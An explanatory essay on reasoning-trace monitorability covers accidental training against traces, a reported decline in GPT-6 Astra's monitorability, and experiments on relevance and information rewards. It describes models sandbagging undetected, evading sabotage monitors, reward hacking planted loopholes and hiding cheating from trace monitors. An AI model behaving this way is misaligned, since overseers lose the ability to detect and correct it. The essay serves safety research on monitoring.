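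Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts three incidents. An earlier error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples to the reward, mostly near the end of training. Before that, Claude Opus 4's traces had been exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this. The article's main concern is the company's procedures. If a developer can't reliably keep traces out of the reward, its other safety tests may leak into training too, and it could then trust misleading results. The article credits Anthropic with disclosing the errors and notes that its safety case did not rely much on traces. Published before OpenAI's own disclosure, it also praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the same mistake.

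Redwood Research estimates that a few hours of work would have been enough to notice the larger error. Its simplest suggestion is to inspect exactly what the reward code receives in 100 random samples. If 8% of samples include the trace, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. For the earlier error, the chance would have been only about 1%. A more thorough check is to alter a trace, leave everything else in the episode unchanged, and see whether the reward changes. Developers can automate this check across many episodes.

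Reasoning traces may become less informative even if graders never see them. OpenAI and Anthropic both train some new models on text from older ones, so habits can pass from one generation to the next. Anthropic says this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to minimise harmful content in their reasoning. Rewards for visible answers can also change how a model writes its trace. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that this has affected Anthropic's models more than the accidents have, because those models don't strongly distinguish between thinking and answering. If he is right, a relevance score would increase a pressure that already exists.

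### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was expanding its monitoring of traces. The following month, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its trace and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra concealed reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text.

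The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. *Astra is hard to monitor* explains that OpenAI tested the model both with and without an incentive to evade the monitors. The OpenAI overview stresses that the evidence of evasion comes mostly from the tests with an incentive, and that Astra violated security and safety restrictions less often than Sol.

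OpenAI's overview doesn't give a cause for the decline, and the two models may differ in many other ways, so the decline is not evidence about the effects of scoring traces. For example, Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a design in which part of the reasoning is not in natural language, though several OpenAI researchers criticised the original news report for causing undue alarm. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* had found that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not seem to reduce monitorability meaningfully, but the decline makes that result less reassuring.

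### Would rewarding relevance have the same effect?

None of these cases involved a reward for relevance. OpenAI's 2025 experiment penalised signs of an intention to cheat, and the accidental graders' scores hardly depended on the reasoning trace. A relevance score might be safer because it rewards a good quality in the reasoning and isn't based on whether the model reveals an intention to cheat.

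GRPO subtracts the group's average from each trace's score, so giving one point to every trace without a certain phrase has exactly the same effect as taking one point from every trace with it. The effect depends on which traces score below the average, not on whether the score is a reward or a penalty.

A relevance judge could give an honest trace a low score even if it isn't looking for misbehaviour. Suppose the policy has memorised the answer to the tank problem. The trace "I have seen this problem before, and the answer is 30" is accurate but mentions neither the pump nor the leak, so the judge might give it 0.2. A derivation made up to fit the memorised answer might get 0.9. Training on these scores would then replace a true account of where the answer came from with a false one. Similarly, a comment about how the tests work may look like a digression from a programming question, even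 though a monitor needs to see it.

A plan to cheat can still be entirely relevant to the task. A judge that scores only relevance may have no reason to mark down a trace that proposes to hard-code the expected outputs. If such plans are also rare, the score will put much more pressure on common features, such as how often the trace refers to the question, than on the plans. OpenAI's deliberate experiments give this view some support, since scoring did not change the properties OpenAI examined. But Redwood Research points out that different properties may change at different speeds, so a result about confidence may not hold for admissions of misbehaviour.

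The accidental cases are less reassuring than they seem, because including a relevance score in the reward for every response would cover about 67 times the share of trajectories that OpenAI's grader scored for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The score would also depend directly on the reasoning trace.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, reports the closest experiment to a soundness score. They used GRPO to train seven-billion-parameter models on tasks with a planted loophole. In the maths task, any negative answer got the same reward as the right one. In the programming task, the policy could write code that worked only for the two tests it had seen. In the third task, which was translating theorems into Lean, the policy could pass the syntax check with a statement that had no real content. Another model of the same size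 read the question and the trace, and gave a higher reward if the policy did not seem to be cheating.

In one example about melting snowballs, the policy's trace reached 1/2, but the policy then answered −50. The monitor, which couldn't see the answer, accepted the reasoning as genuine. In programming, cheating declined for about the first 400 steps and then returned, but the traces no longer showed it.

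In the maths and Lean tasks, traces became misleading even when the reward ignored them, and the monitor's reward made this worse. The researchers had made it easier for the model to discover how to cheat, by fine-tuning it on examples in programming and putting hints in the prompt in maths, so these runs don't show how often the problem would arise without that help.

A judge that saw both the trace and the answer could easily catch the snowball response, because 1/2 doesn't lead to −50. This is a reason to use soundness scores that check whether the trace supports the answer. A relevance score that ignores the answer doesn't penalize the policy for giving an answer its trace doesn't support. Neither score can expose a justification that the policy invented for an answer it had already chosen.

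### Rewarding traces that predict the answer

Anwar and colleagues propose adding a reward for traces that carry information about the policy's own output. They measure this by *mutual information*, which is how much knowing the trace helps to predict the output once the question is known. For output o, its own trace z and question x, the estimate is

I = log p(o | z, x) − log [average of p(o | zₖ, x) over all traces zₖ in the group]

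The first term is high if the output is likely after its own trace. The second is high if the output is about as likely after the other traces, which means this trace made little difference. The estimate doesn't need labels or a judge.

Suppose that, in a group of eight traces for the tank problem, seven reach 30 and one reaches 15 by wrongly adding the leak to the pump. Each answer has a probability of 0.9 after a trace that leads to it and 0 after the others. The average probability of 15 is 0.9/8, so its estimate is log 8, or about 2.08. The average for 30 is about 0.79, so its estimate is only about 0.13. By this measure, the wrong trace is more informative than the right ones because its answer is harder to predict from the question alone. The researchers cap the extra reward, at 0.1 in the maths task, which limits this effect.

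If all eight traces calculate 30, the estimate is 0 for each. It is also 0 if the policy has memorised the answer and would give it after any trace. The reward is the same in both cases, but cutting a trace short and measuring the change in the answer's probability can distinguish them.

The theory behind the method sets a limit on what any monitor can do. Let Y be the property a developer wants to detect, such as cheating. Reading the trace in addition to the question can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most

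√(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

where I(Y; Z | X) is the information that the trace Z carries about Y once the question X is known. If the trace carries no information about the output, it can't help to detect cheating in that output. The reverse doesn't hold, since a trace can be informative about the output without revealing the property in question.

The extra reward worked well on two of the three tasks. With the monitor's reward still in place, the policy unlearned cheating in programming and never took it up in maths, and the monitor stayed accurate. In the Lean task, cheating became less common but didn't disappear, and the monitor didn't stay as accurate. These results are averages over three runs. The method makes the trace match the output, but both can be wrong. In the snowball example, the policy trained with the extra reward wrote 1/2 in both its trace and its answer, which is a clear improvement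 for a monitor, but the right answer was 1/5.

The method can also repair damage after training. Anwar and colleagues took the programming model that cheated most under monitor pressure and trained it further on the new reward, with a penalty for changing its outputs too much. They did not reward it for passing tests or satisfying the monitor. The monitor's accuracy returned to about 79%, its level before any reinforcement learning, and the model's cheating fell below its original rate.

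In another experiment, the same researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, which cut its median trace from 886 tokens to 256 without reducing its accuracy. But its score for *coverage*, meaning whether a trace contains the reasoning needed to reproduce the answer, fell from 0.89 to 0.74. Further training on the information reward raised coverage to 0.86, with a median trace of 598 tokens. GPT-5-mini assigned the coverage scores, so they are themselves a judge's opinion, but they suggest that a monitor may need reasoning that the model can do without. A relevance judge that penalises every aside could similarly reduce coverage.

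A policy could exploit the information reward by copying its answer into the trace. Anwar and colleagues did not see this happen, and they suggest this is because the answer is usually not settled while the policy is writing the trace. Longer training on problems with memorised answers would be a harder test. The reward may also fail to bring out other things developers want to know. In one experiment, the share of Qwen3-32B's traces mentioning that the model was being evaluated rose from 11.8% to 28.1% with a strong penalty on changes to the output, but fell to 7.2% with a weak one. Each figure comes from a single run.

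Designers who want to use a relevance score could measure its effect on monitorability. OpenAI has released datasets and code for many of its monitorability tests. A designer could train two copies of a policy on tasks with a known loophole, adding the relevance score to the reward for only one, and then compare how often the same monitor catches each copy cheating. The monitor should be a different model from the relevance judge, and it should be tested once with the traces alone and once with both traces and actions. If the copy trained on relevance is harder to catch only when the monitor sees the traces alone, its traces have become less informative, but the monitor can still detect the cheating from its actions.
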